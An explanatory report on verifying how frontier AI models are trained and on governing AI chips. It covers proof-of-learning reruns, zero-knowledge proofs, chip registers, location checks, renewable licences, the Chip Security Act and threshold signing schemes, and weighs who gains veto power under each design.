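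*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists what a checker could learn from such a log: how much compute the run used, whether the data included code for breaking into computers, and how much of the training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. The checker could also test the checkpoints to see when a dangerous ability appeared.

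A log can't show that the developer didn't train another model and leave it out. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* addresses that problem separately, by looking for a property that ordinary use of a model has and large training runs lack. As with any commitment, an unaltered log may still be false, and the hash-chained training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) has this limit too. Somebody has to redo some of the training to check whether it happened as recorded.

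### Rerunning random segments

Shavit adapted an earlier method called Proof-of-Learning to large training runs:

1. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and gives the checker hashes of the whole log, but not the log itself.
2. The checker picks some segments at random. A segment is the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
3. The developer loads the data, settings and checkpoints for those segments into a *trusted cluster*, a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
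4. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint of each segment, repeats the training and compares the result with the second.
5. The checker learns whether the segments passed, without seeing the data or the weights.

Shavit adds two precautions. The starting weights in the log must be generated from a short seed by a known random number generator. Otherwise a developer could report one run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations as four unrelated runs of 7.5 × 10²⁴, each below the EU's threshold. The developer should also commit to the data and settings before training starts, so that it can't invent data afterwards to fit the result. This is hard for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training.

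Suppose a log has 1,000 segments, 10 of them are false, and the checker reruns 100 at random. The checker has a 90 percent chance of missing any given false segment, so the chance of missing all ten is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and the chance of catching at least one is about 65 percent. Rerunning 300 segments raises this to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. But if only one segment is false, rerunning 100 catches it 10 percent of the time, so a careful cheat would tamper with as few segments as possible.

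Rerunning 100 of 1,000 segments also means repeating a tenth of the training. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speeds that Sastry and colleagues assumed, a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 148 days to repeat a tenth of that. If a law made passing the check a condition of release, an honest developer would have to wait about five months.

Shorter segments reduce the work. If the developer cuts the same run into 100,000 segments and 1 percent of them are false, rerunning 100 segments still gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one false segment. The cluster would repeat only 0.1 percent of the training, which takes about a day and a half. But the developer has to store 100 times as many checkpoints, or 81,000 terabytes.

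### Why reruns differ

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI training, divides long sums among many threads that can finish in a different order each time. Every training step builds on the last, so the small differences accumulate.

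The checker therefore accepts a segment if ‖*W* − *W*′‖ < ε, where *W* is the developer's checkpoint, *W*′ is the result of the rerun, ‖*W* − *W*′‖ is the distance between them across all the weights, and ε is the tolerance. If ε is too small, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too large, dishonest ones can hide changes within it. According to *SciCheck* (2026), later researchers showed how to construct false logs that pass the Proof-of-Learning check and cost less than honest training. Shavit's proposal needs a stronger guarantee, which he leaves as an open problem, because a government might willingly pay double to hide a forbidden run.

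As a partial answer, Shavit suggests that checkers keep some tests secret, much as international nuclear inspectors do not disclose all their methods. This would deter cheating, but an honest developer that failed a secret test would have trouble contesting the result.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance by experiment. It repeats honest training on different GPUs and measures how far the *gradients*, the corrections computed at each step, differ. Tampering can show up more clearly in gradients than in the weights. The check wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5 percent of the time under fixed settings, and at most 1.1 percent of the time with the same tolerance in other conditions.

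Even if a check wrongly failed only one honest segment in 200, a checker who reran 100 segments would see at least one false alarm about 39 percent of the time. Whoever sets the tolerance and decides what follows a failed match could use that discretion against an honest developer. Su and colleagues remove some of this discretion by fixing the tolerance publicly before training begins. Requiring a second checker to repeat any failed segment would remove more.

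Developers can also force their chips to add numbers in a fixed order, so that reruns match exactly and no tolerance is needed. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports an overhead of 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. Exact reruns are harder for the largest models because, with one common way of splitting a model across chips, the required settings reduce communication speed by 64 to 89 percent.

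### Five designs and whom they ask us to trust

**A shared data centre.** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. Each country would rerun parts of the other's declared work in a data centre that both trust not to leak. The data centre could require new chips, or staff who live on site with little outside contact, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to six years to develop. They compare the secrecy of the code and weights to that of the locations of nuclear weapons.

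The design could miss forbidden computation because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations without repeats might use 1.5 × 10²⁵ with them. A developer could claim that the extra 5 × 10²⁴ operations were repeats when it had used them for something forbidden. The single site is also a potential chokepoint, since whoever controls its schedule can keep a developer waiting. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement with isolated checking sites and zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback.

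OVIG, a system by Su and colleagues, is for companies that pay a provider to adapt an existing model. The provider puts down a deposit and publishes commitments to its work. A committee then reruns randomly selected segments, and the provider loses money if one fails. No single member can decide the outcome, but the system assumes that most members are honest. A dishonest majority could approve false work or, presumably, reject honest work.

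OVIG caught every instance of four common kinds of cheating, such as skipping data, and a more sophisticated attack also failed. It does not cover training a model from scratch, tampering with the optimiser state, or deviations small enough to stay within the tolerance. It also does not keep the data private during a dispute, which would deter most leading developers.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or alter. The provider trains on ordinary chips and commits to intermediate results. The customer later picks a few layers of the model and a few training steps, and the protected processor recomputes that part of the training. The weights never leave the provider's premises, and the customer learns only whether the check passed.

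Customers have to trust the processor's manufacturer, because Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the protected hardware. The design covers only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the model's answers to users. For answers computed in a common 16-bit number format, the rounding errors were so large that an attacker could hide tampering in them. The records also took up at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples in the main test, or roughly 87 terabytes for a million.

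*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a single platform that trains the model for the developer, records the inputs and outputs, and signs the record with its own key. Nobody needs to rerun the training to check the record, because the platform did the training itself. But anyone who stole the key could sign false records, and the platform does not detect poisoned data, which someone has altered to make the model misbehave. Developers also can't run their own code on the platform, which rules out most frontier research.

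Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. If the law then required a signed record for every model, the platform's operator could stop a developer from training at all by refusing its jobs. None of the other four designs gives anyone such a direct veto.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the developer's own computers produce a certificate that anyone can check with little computation. At every training step, the software adds a compact fingerprint of the weights to a signed chain. It also replays about 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random. It is hard to swap in different weights between replays without changing so many fingerprints that a replay would probably catch the swap.

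This design comes closest to having no gatekeeper, but the signatures come from a disguised program on the developer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or alter this program. That seems reasonable for the use they propose, a university group competing on a leaderboard, but it is much riskier for a large AI company with excellent engineers and complete control of the machine. Outsiders also can't confirm that a developer left out particular data unless the developer opens the whole training process to them.

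| Design | Whom or what one must trust | Measured cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data centre (Scher and Thiergart) | The site's staff and equipment | None | None |
| Committee (Su and colleagues) | A majority of its members | 14.3% more computation | Qwen3 language models; vision and diffusion models |
| Protected hardware (Jin and colleagues) | The processor's manufacturer | 11–28% more training time; 30–122 seconds to check a block | Qwen3 with 14 billion weights, and smaller models |
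| Single platform (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | The operator and its signing key | About 0.4 seconds per record | Small models on one consumer GPU |
| Public checking (Liu and Sharma) | A disguised program on the developer's machine | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 100 million to 2 billion weights |

The tests used different tasks and hardware, so their costs are not directly comparable. All the tests were far below frontier scale. Llama 3.1 has about 29 times as many weights as the 14-billion-weight model and about 200 times as many as the largest model that Liu and Sharma tested.

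### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could prove, for example, that one training step turns the weights behind one published hash into the weights behind another, without showing anyone either set. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works:

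1. The developer rewrites the training step as an enormous set of equations.
2. It commits to the weights, the data and every intermediate value.
3. It answers random challenges about whether the equations hold. Much of AI training consists of long sums, and a method called *sumcheck* halves a sum in each round, so a sum with a billion terms takes only 30 rounds. A developer with a wrong total would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer along the way.
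4. The answers form a short proof, which anyone can check in seconds or less.

This removes the need for a trusted cluster or a committee, but producing the proofs is very slow. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of light fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to a fixed model, takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At four minutes per step, proving a 10,000-step job that runs in around 40 minutes would take about four weeks on one GPU.

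Proving the full training of a frontier model is much less feasible. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that such a proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would bring a $100 million run to $50 trillion.

The method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) saves money by ignoring the individual training steps and proving only that the committed model gets a claimed score on text the auditor supplies. Xia and colleagues list a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and one 512-token passage, counting only the parts of the calculation that the method covers. An auditor could use the proof to confirm a test result without seeing the weights, but not to find out what data the developer had used for training.

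Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to combine proofs with random sampling. The developer would publish hashes of intermediate results throughout the run, and the auditor's device would record a fingerprint of the traffic between the developer's machines. The auditor would then pick numbers at random from a step, and the developer would have to prove only that those numbers were correct. If 1 percent of the numbers in a result were wrong and the auditor picked 4,605, the chance of missing them all would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

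They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training and that a working prototype is about 36 months away. Neither estimate is based on a complete system, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of training that computes the corrections to the weights, at a useful scale. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are now common at the frontier. The design still relies on the auditor's device to show that the calculations took place on the developer's machines.

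Proofs of training usually hide the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the procedure private too, but outsiders could still infer the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

### A central archive or published commitments

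A regulator could require developers to send their full logs to a central archive. This would prevent a company from destroying evidence after an accident and let investigators rerun any part of the training years later, even if the company had gone bankrupt.

But, like any central store of weights, the archive would expose every developer to a single break-in. If five developers each trained two models the size of Llama 3.1 in a year and saved 1,000 checkpoints per run, the archive would grow by about 8,100 terabytes a year. To get a working model, a thief would need only the last checkpoint from one run, which is less than a terabyte. Officials could also study a company's methods without its knowledge, or pass them to a favoured competitor.

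Alternatively, developers could keep their own logs and publish cryptographic commitments to them. With a hash tree like those used for website certificates, one published hash can fix the content of 1,000 checkpoints, and a 320-byte proof can show that a given checkpoint is among them. Publishing that hash in several independent append-only logs would guard against a developer showing different hashes to different checkers. A checker sees only the log segments it requests, and the developer knows which ones it requested.

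But a hash is useless if the developer has deleted the file it was computed from. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A law would also have to say how long developers must keep their logs, and punish a missing log at least as severely as the worst violation it could have revealed. Otherwise a guilty company would be better off deleting it. Even then, a bankrupt company might have little to lose, so the archive would still have an advantage in that case.

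A developer that commits to its log only at the end of a run has months to prepare a false one, so it should publish hashes as training proceeds. Competitors could then see when it was training a large model. Publishing on a fixed schedule, with meaningless entries when nothing is happening, would hide this with almost no extra work.

Developers could begin without waiting for a law. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of the logs from their large runs and help one another check them. This would test the method in practice and create a record that nobody could secretly change after an accident, though it would not rule out undisclosed models.

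## Tracking AI chips and controlling their use

A developer can leave a secret model out of its logs, but it can't train the model without chips, which are much easier to track than data, software or weights. One reason is that few companies make them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain in which TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips, Nvidia designs them, ASML supplies essential machinery, and most of the key companies are in countries allied with the United States. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips in 2023.

 

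The largest training runs also need large sites. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a typical number for a frontier developer. At 700 watts each, 100,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, not including cooling, which is enough that an electricity company will notice. Inspectors can use power consumption to decide which sites to visit and then count the chips there, although they can't tell from power consumption alone whether a site is training AI or running a climate simulation.

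### Cloud providers' records and customer checks

Many developers rent chips from cloud providers, which already keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Ansari thinks these records could be used for oversight today. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, would have made providers report any cluster with fast internal connections that was capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At 990 trillion operations per second per chip, that is about 101,000 chips.

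Providers can also ask customers, as banks do, to identify themselves and their real owners and to state the purpose of the work. A customer can get around both measures by dividing a job among several providers. Ansari cites a calculation that the training run for BLOOM, an open model, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could pass as 58 jobs of 10²² each. Providers could catch this by pooling their records, but whoever ran the pool would see most of the industry's rented computing. A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold.

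Software can help to find undeclared training. In one test, it recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy. But when training is rare, most of the jobs it flags could still be something else. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are large training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six flags would be false. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works against customers who disguise their jobs.

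The US tightened its rules on rented chips in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that foreign data centres now need a US licence to supply companies based in China with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 points on the usual American measure, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number, in this case 16. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. At 30 percent of peak speed, they would take around 17 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the rule covers customers far below the frontier.

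Nvidia has reportedly gone further than the rule by demanding customer lists from *neoclouds*, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, before it allocates them any chips. A developer that one cloud provider rejects can try another, but a neocloud that loses its Nvidia allocation may be unable to get chips elsewhere while they are scarce. Nvidia could use its position to stop smuggling, or to favour neoclouds whose customers it likes. It has not published its requirements, so a neocloud that receives fewer chips would have trouble finding out why.

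### Chip registers

A chip register lists each advanced chip's unique number, owner and location, from manufacture until destruction. The number could come from tiny manufacturing differences that identify a chip like a fingerprint, though Ansari notes that this technique needs more research. Few factories make these chips, so the first entry is easy, but later entries depend on owners honestly reporting sales and moves.

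Inspectors can check a register by sampling. If 5 percent of the chips registered at a site are missing and inspectors look for 50 at random, they have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one absent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The visit has to be a surprise, because an owner who knows the date could borrow chips to fill the gaps.

A register shows a government which companies own enough chips to train a powerful model, though it doesn't let its operator stop a chip. A safety office needs that information to find undeclared training, but a corrupt government could use it to decide whom to raid or pressure. Sastry and colleagues also recognise this danger.

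### Measuring distance by signal delay

Registers say where a chip should be. Signal delay can help to check where it is:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a signal takes one millisecond to go from a server to a chip and back, the chip is therefore at most 150 kilometres from the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the realistic maximum to about 100 kilometres. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

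Slow equipment can make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer as long as only the chip can sign the answer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server, however good its connection. A fast answer can therefore show that a chip is near Singapore, but a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip has left.

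The main weakness is the chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart point out that somebody who extracts it can fake the chip's location, so a computer in Singapore could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Ansari cites an estimate that the method would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

Nvidia already uses signal delay in Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring data-centre chips that it announced in December 2025. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*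 (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date and that, according to the research centre CSET, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

### What a chip can attest

The signed answer in a location check is a simple attestation, a statement by a chip about what it is or what software it runs. An H100 contains a secret key from the factory. When the chip starts up, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the basic software that controls it. It can then sign a report that lets someone elsewhere confirm the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware.

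Regulators would like chips to attest to much more, such as how much computing a training run used or whether a safety test took place. To do that, the chip would have to run the work in its own trusted execution environment. Similar protection on ordinary processors has a poor record. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's version, SGX, for instance by interfering with the processor's voltage. The H100's protections are meant for customers who share a data centre, and don't protect the chip from an owner who attacks it physically.

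Attestation also gives the manufacturer some power, because others rely on the manufacturer to confirm which chips are genuine. If a regulator accepted reports only from chips that Nvidia vouched for, Nvidia could withdraw its approval of a developer's chips. The chips would still work, but the developer could no longer use them to show compliance.

### Licences that a chip must renew

A renewable licence lets its issuer stop a chip directly. The chip works only while it holds a valid licence, signed by an authority whose public key is built into the chip. When the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. One design would cut performance to 1 percent, so 100,000 chips would do the work of 1,000.

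The hardware researcher James Petrie has designed a version that is hard to remove. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, and each one controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. A block generates a random number, the authority signs it, and the block adds to its allowance of computing. 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The public key is part of the circuit, so the owner can't replace it, but nobody else can easily replace it either if a thief steals the matching private key.

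A stop command would be simpler, but a smuggler could block it by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Licences avoid this problem because a chip stops working if the issuer doesn't renew its licence.

Suppose every chip has a 30-day licence and renewal dates are evenly spread. If the only issuer stops renewing licences, one-thirtieth of the chips stop working each day, and all of them have stopped by day 30. A developer with 100,000 chips would lose about 3,300 a day, and a large training run would be disrupted almost immediately because its chips have to work together. The result is the same whether the issuer has suffered a cyberattack, run out of staff or decided to punish the developer.

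Short licences limit how long smuggled chips can run, but they also give the issuer a faster and more powerful veto over everyone else. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. If the government had refused to renew chip licences for the same period, 60 percent of the affected chips would have stopped under 30-day licences, compared with about 5 percent under one-year licences. A smuggled chip would keep running for an average of 15 days under a 30-day licence and six months under a one-year licence.

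### FlexHEG

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would combine measurement, attestation and licences in one device. Petrie and colleagues propose adding a second processor, the *guarantee processor*, between the AI chip and the outside world. According to Ansari, this processor monitors the instructions and data going in and out, and encrypts what leaves. It could count the operations in a training run, record hashes of the training data, or block the chip from joining a cluster above an agreed size.

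Both processors sit inside a sealed enclosure with sensors. If someone tries to open it, the guarantee processor erases its secret keys, and it can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip. An owner could destroy the chip but would struggle to bypass the rules and keep using it. A faulty sensor could also destroy an honest owner's chip, which may have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

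The guarantee processor would accept new rules after the chip has been sold, because regulators don't yet know which rules they will need. This flexibility matters most for the distribution of power, since whoever can sign the updates can turn a device that counts operations into one that forbids them. If the manufacturer signs alone, its government can pressure it. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval from all or most of a defined group of governments for certain operations, but nobody has settled who would belong to the group or what the chip should do if a government doesn't answer. They also recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor, which would let outsiders study how it works but not decide what rules it enforces.

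The design could also slow training, because all traffic passes through the guarantee processor. No one has published a measurement of how large the slowdown would be.

### How soon this could work

O'Gara and colleagues based their 2025 survey on a workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They found location checks and licences promising, but listed protection against tampering, the owner's privacy and the variety of data-centre designs as unsolved problems. They want researchers to start now because hardware takes years to develop, and governments can decide later whether to use it. Ansari's 2026 survey rates 20 mechanisms. Its "near-term" rating means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "needs research" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

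| Mechanism | What the operator gains | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | Information about customers' computing | Available now |
| Customer identity checks | Information about customers, and grounds to refuse them | Near-term |
| Chip register | A list of chips and their owners | Near-term |
| Location checks by signal delay | The approximate location of each chip | Near-term in software; strong tamper resistance needs research |
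| Attestation | Evidence of what a chip is and what it runs | Near-term for commercial uses; needs research to withstand governments |
| Renewable licences | The ability to slow or stop chips | Needs research |
| FlexHEG | The ability to check and enforce changing rules | Needs research |

So the mechanisms that could give someone a veto are the furthest from use. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres, or five and a half to eight years in total. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one version of FlexHEG, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips.

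The protection needed depends on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid a fee will probably look for flaws in the firmware, which manufacturers know how to fix. A well-funded criminal group could measure a chip's power use to work out its secret key, and Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for defences against this. A government laboratory could open a chip and rewire it, but doing so thousands of times would be impractical. A government would do better to tamper with the design or the factory, which could compromise every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering to inspectors, as nuclear safeguards do, over hardware meant to prevent it.

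In the meantime, chips may become harder to control. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry. Developers have also trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. One such project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results between sites only once every 38 minutes. Ansari thinks that if these methods keep improving, large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Models trained this way are still far from the frontier, but chip controls will probably become less effective over time.

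### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips through the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The act is one of three chip measures in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), which reported on 9 December that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. The other two would restrict sales of advanced AI chips and of chipmaking equipment to China.

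In July, Beijing objected to a move to add the three measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last important approval on 3 December. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

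Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The department could choose the mechanism, which need not be inside the chip. Periodic inspections and location checks based on signal delay would both count. The department could also keep a register of every exported chip's location and user.

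Companies would have to tell the department if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was in an allowed place. A broken connection could put an honest owner under suspicion. The department could not use the location check to turn off the chip, but it already decides on export licences and could refuse one for the owner's next order. The bill would strengthen the government's existing control over exports but give it no new power over chips in use.

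Rehman, who says she has no legal background, thinks the bill is too weak. She wants surprise inspections and a compulsory record of chip locations, and she objects to the first deadline being extended from 180 days to a year. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so they might not be in place until four years after enactment.

The industry objects that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*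 (2026), which retells an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, so Foster is the only source for this account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes it easier to believe.

O'Gara and colleagues also make a commercial case for the checks. They argue that if chip owners can prove where their chips are, the United States has less reason to restrict sales to countries that smugglers use as a route to China.

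### Kill switches and the quarrel with China

Nvidia's best-known argument is against kill switches, which the bill does not require. In August 2025 the company said that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and should not have any. Its security chief, David Reber, argued that a built-in off switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He contrasted it with software such as a phone's remote-wipe function, which the owner chooses to use and can control.

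This is a strong argument against renewable licences, because a stolen signing key or a failed issuer could affect every chip that depends on it. It is much weaker against location checks, because a thief who broke into a location service might learn where the chips are, which could be valuable, but could not stop them from working. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), also says that Fleet Intelligence is not a remote off switch. But Reber's point about choice applies less well to Fleet Intelligence now that Nvidia requires some customers to use it.

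China's internet regulator had already raised the subject when it summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip on 31 July 2025, citing both the tracking proposals in Congress and claims that remote shutdown technology was ready. It published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that there was one. The regulator may have had commercial motives, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, but a foreign buyer without such motives would also have reason to worry.

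A buyer can't easily confirm that a chip will never do more than report its location. O'Gara and colleagues note that some of these mechanisms need only a firmware or driver update, and discuss using location checks to deactivate chips in forbidden countries. Nvidia signs the firmware, and the US government can pressure Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill rules out kill switches. That may be right, but a later Congress could change the law.

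Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to be checked before they could connect. The licence issuer could then stop chips from operating, a power the Chip Security Act does not grant.

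## Ways to verify without giving one authority a veto

If one office issues every chip licence, it can stop every chip. A *threshold scheme* divides such a power among *n* parties and lets them act only when *k* of them agree. Clipper's two escrow agents formed such a scheme, as do the witnesses that sign a public log's tree heads.

### How many signatures to require

If a scheme requires signatures from *k* of *n* parties, one party can act alone only if *k* = 1, because then its signature is enough. It can block alone only if *k* = *n*, because otherwise the remaining *n* − 1 parties can still supply *k* signatures. Avoiding both problems therefore requires 2 ≤ *k* ≤ *n* − 1. No value of *k* satisfies this with two parties, so the smallest workable scheme is two of three.

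The Clipper chip's key escrow system required two agencies to release a key together, so either one could block the release. That was reasonable for wiretaps, where a wrongful refusal left a call private. The same rule in a system for approving AI models would give each of two offices a veto.

Even experts can get this choice wrong. The International Association for Cryptologic Research split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three shares to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could collude to read the votes. One trustee lost his share, and the association had to void the election (Schneier, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It then decided to require only two of the three shares (Slashdot, *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key*, 2025), which means that losing one share will no longer ruin an election,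 but two dishonest trustees could read the votes.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each party has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning it would sign an approval it should refuse, and a separate 10 percent chance of being obstructive, meaning it would withhold a signature it should give. Suppose also that no party's behaviour affects another's.

| Signatures required | Chance of wrongful approval | Chance of wrongful blocking |
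|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 10% |
| Two of two | 1% | 19% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8.1% |

Suppose each party has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt and a 10 percent chance of being obstructive, independently of the others. If both of two parties must sign, a wrongful approval requires two corrupt parties (0.1² = 1 percent), but a wrongful block requires only one obstructive party (1 − 0.9² = 19 percent). If any three of five must sign, a wrongful approval requires at least three corrupt parties, which has a probability of 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86 percent. A wrongful block is equally likely, because two refusals still leave three signatures and so at least three parties must obstruct.

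A three-of-five rule is therefore more than eleven times as safe as a single party in both respects. But five bodies cost more than one and compete for the same scarce experts.

### Signers who depend on the same person or product

These figures hold only if the parties are independent. Suppose a minister appoints two of the five members of a panel, who both obey. The minister then needs only one more signature, and the chance that at least one of the other three members is corrupt is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. A minister who appoints three obedient members doesn't need anyone else. If one person can appoint and dismiss all five, the panel is no safer than that person acting alone. Clipper had this weakness because both of its agencies answered to the president.

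A common supplier can cause the same problem without bad intentions. If all five members keep their signing keys in the same model of device, and there is a 2 percent chance that a flaw lets a thief use every key, the chance of a wrongful approval rises from 0.86 to about 2.8 percent. Adding members who use the same device would not help, because the thief would get their keys too. Using different appointing bodies and suppliers restores some independence, but it requires more administration, and the equipment may not work well together.

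### The keyholders of the internet's root

The internet has used a threshold scheme since 2010. The directories that translate domain names into network addresses can carry digital signatures, which let software detect false entries. These signatures form a chain up to a single root key. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the American nonprofit ICANN, operates the root key. The company Verisign manages the key below it, which signs the top-level directory from day to day.

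The rules are in the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) of IANA, the name under which PTI does this work. The root key is stored in tamper-resistant hardware at two American sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Each site has seven officers, and three of them must insert their cards to activate the hardware and stay for as long as it is active. A different group of seven people holds the pieces of a backup key, and rebuilding it takes five of them. None of these people may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. The seven officers at each site come from seven different countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*.

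Five of a site's seven officers would have to stay away to prevent a signing, but three absent holders can prevent a recovery. This difference is sensible because signing is routine and missing one could disrupt the whole internet, while rebuilding the key is rare and would be disastrous if the wrong people did it.

The participants hold four ceremonies a year and produce three months of signatures at each one. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days. The system is fail-closed, since the signatures would run out if the ceremonies stopped, but the reserve leaves time for repairs. This helped in February 2020, when a safe jammed before a ceremony. A locksmith needed two days to drill it open, and three officers extended their stay, one of them recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020).

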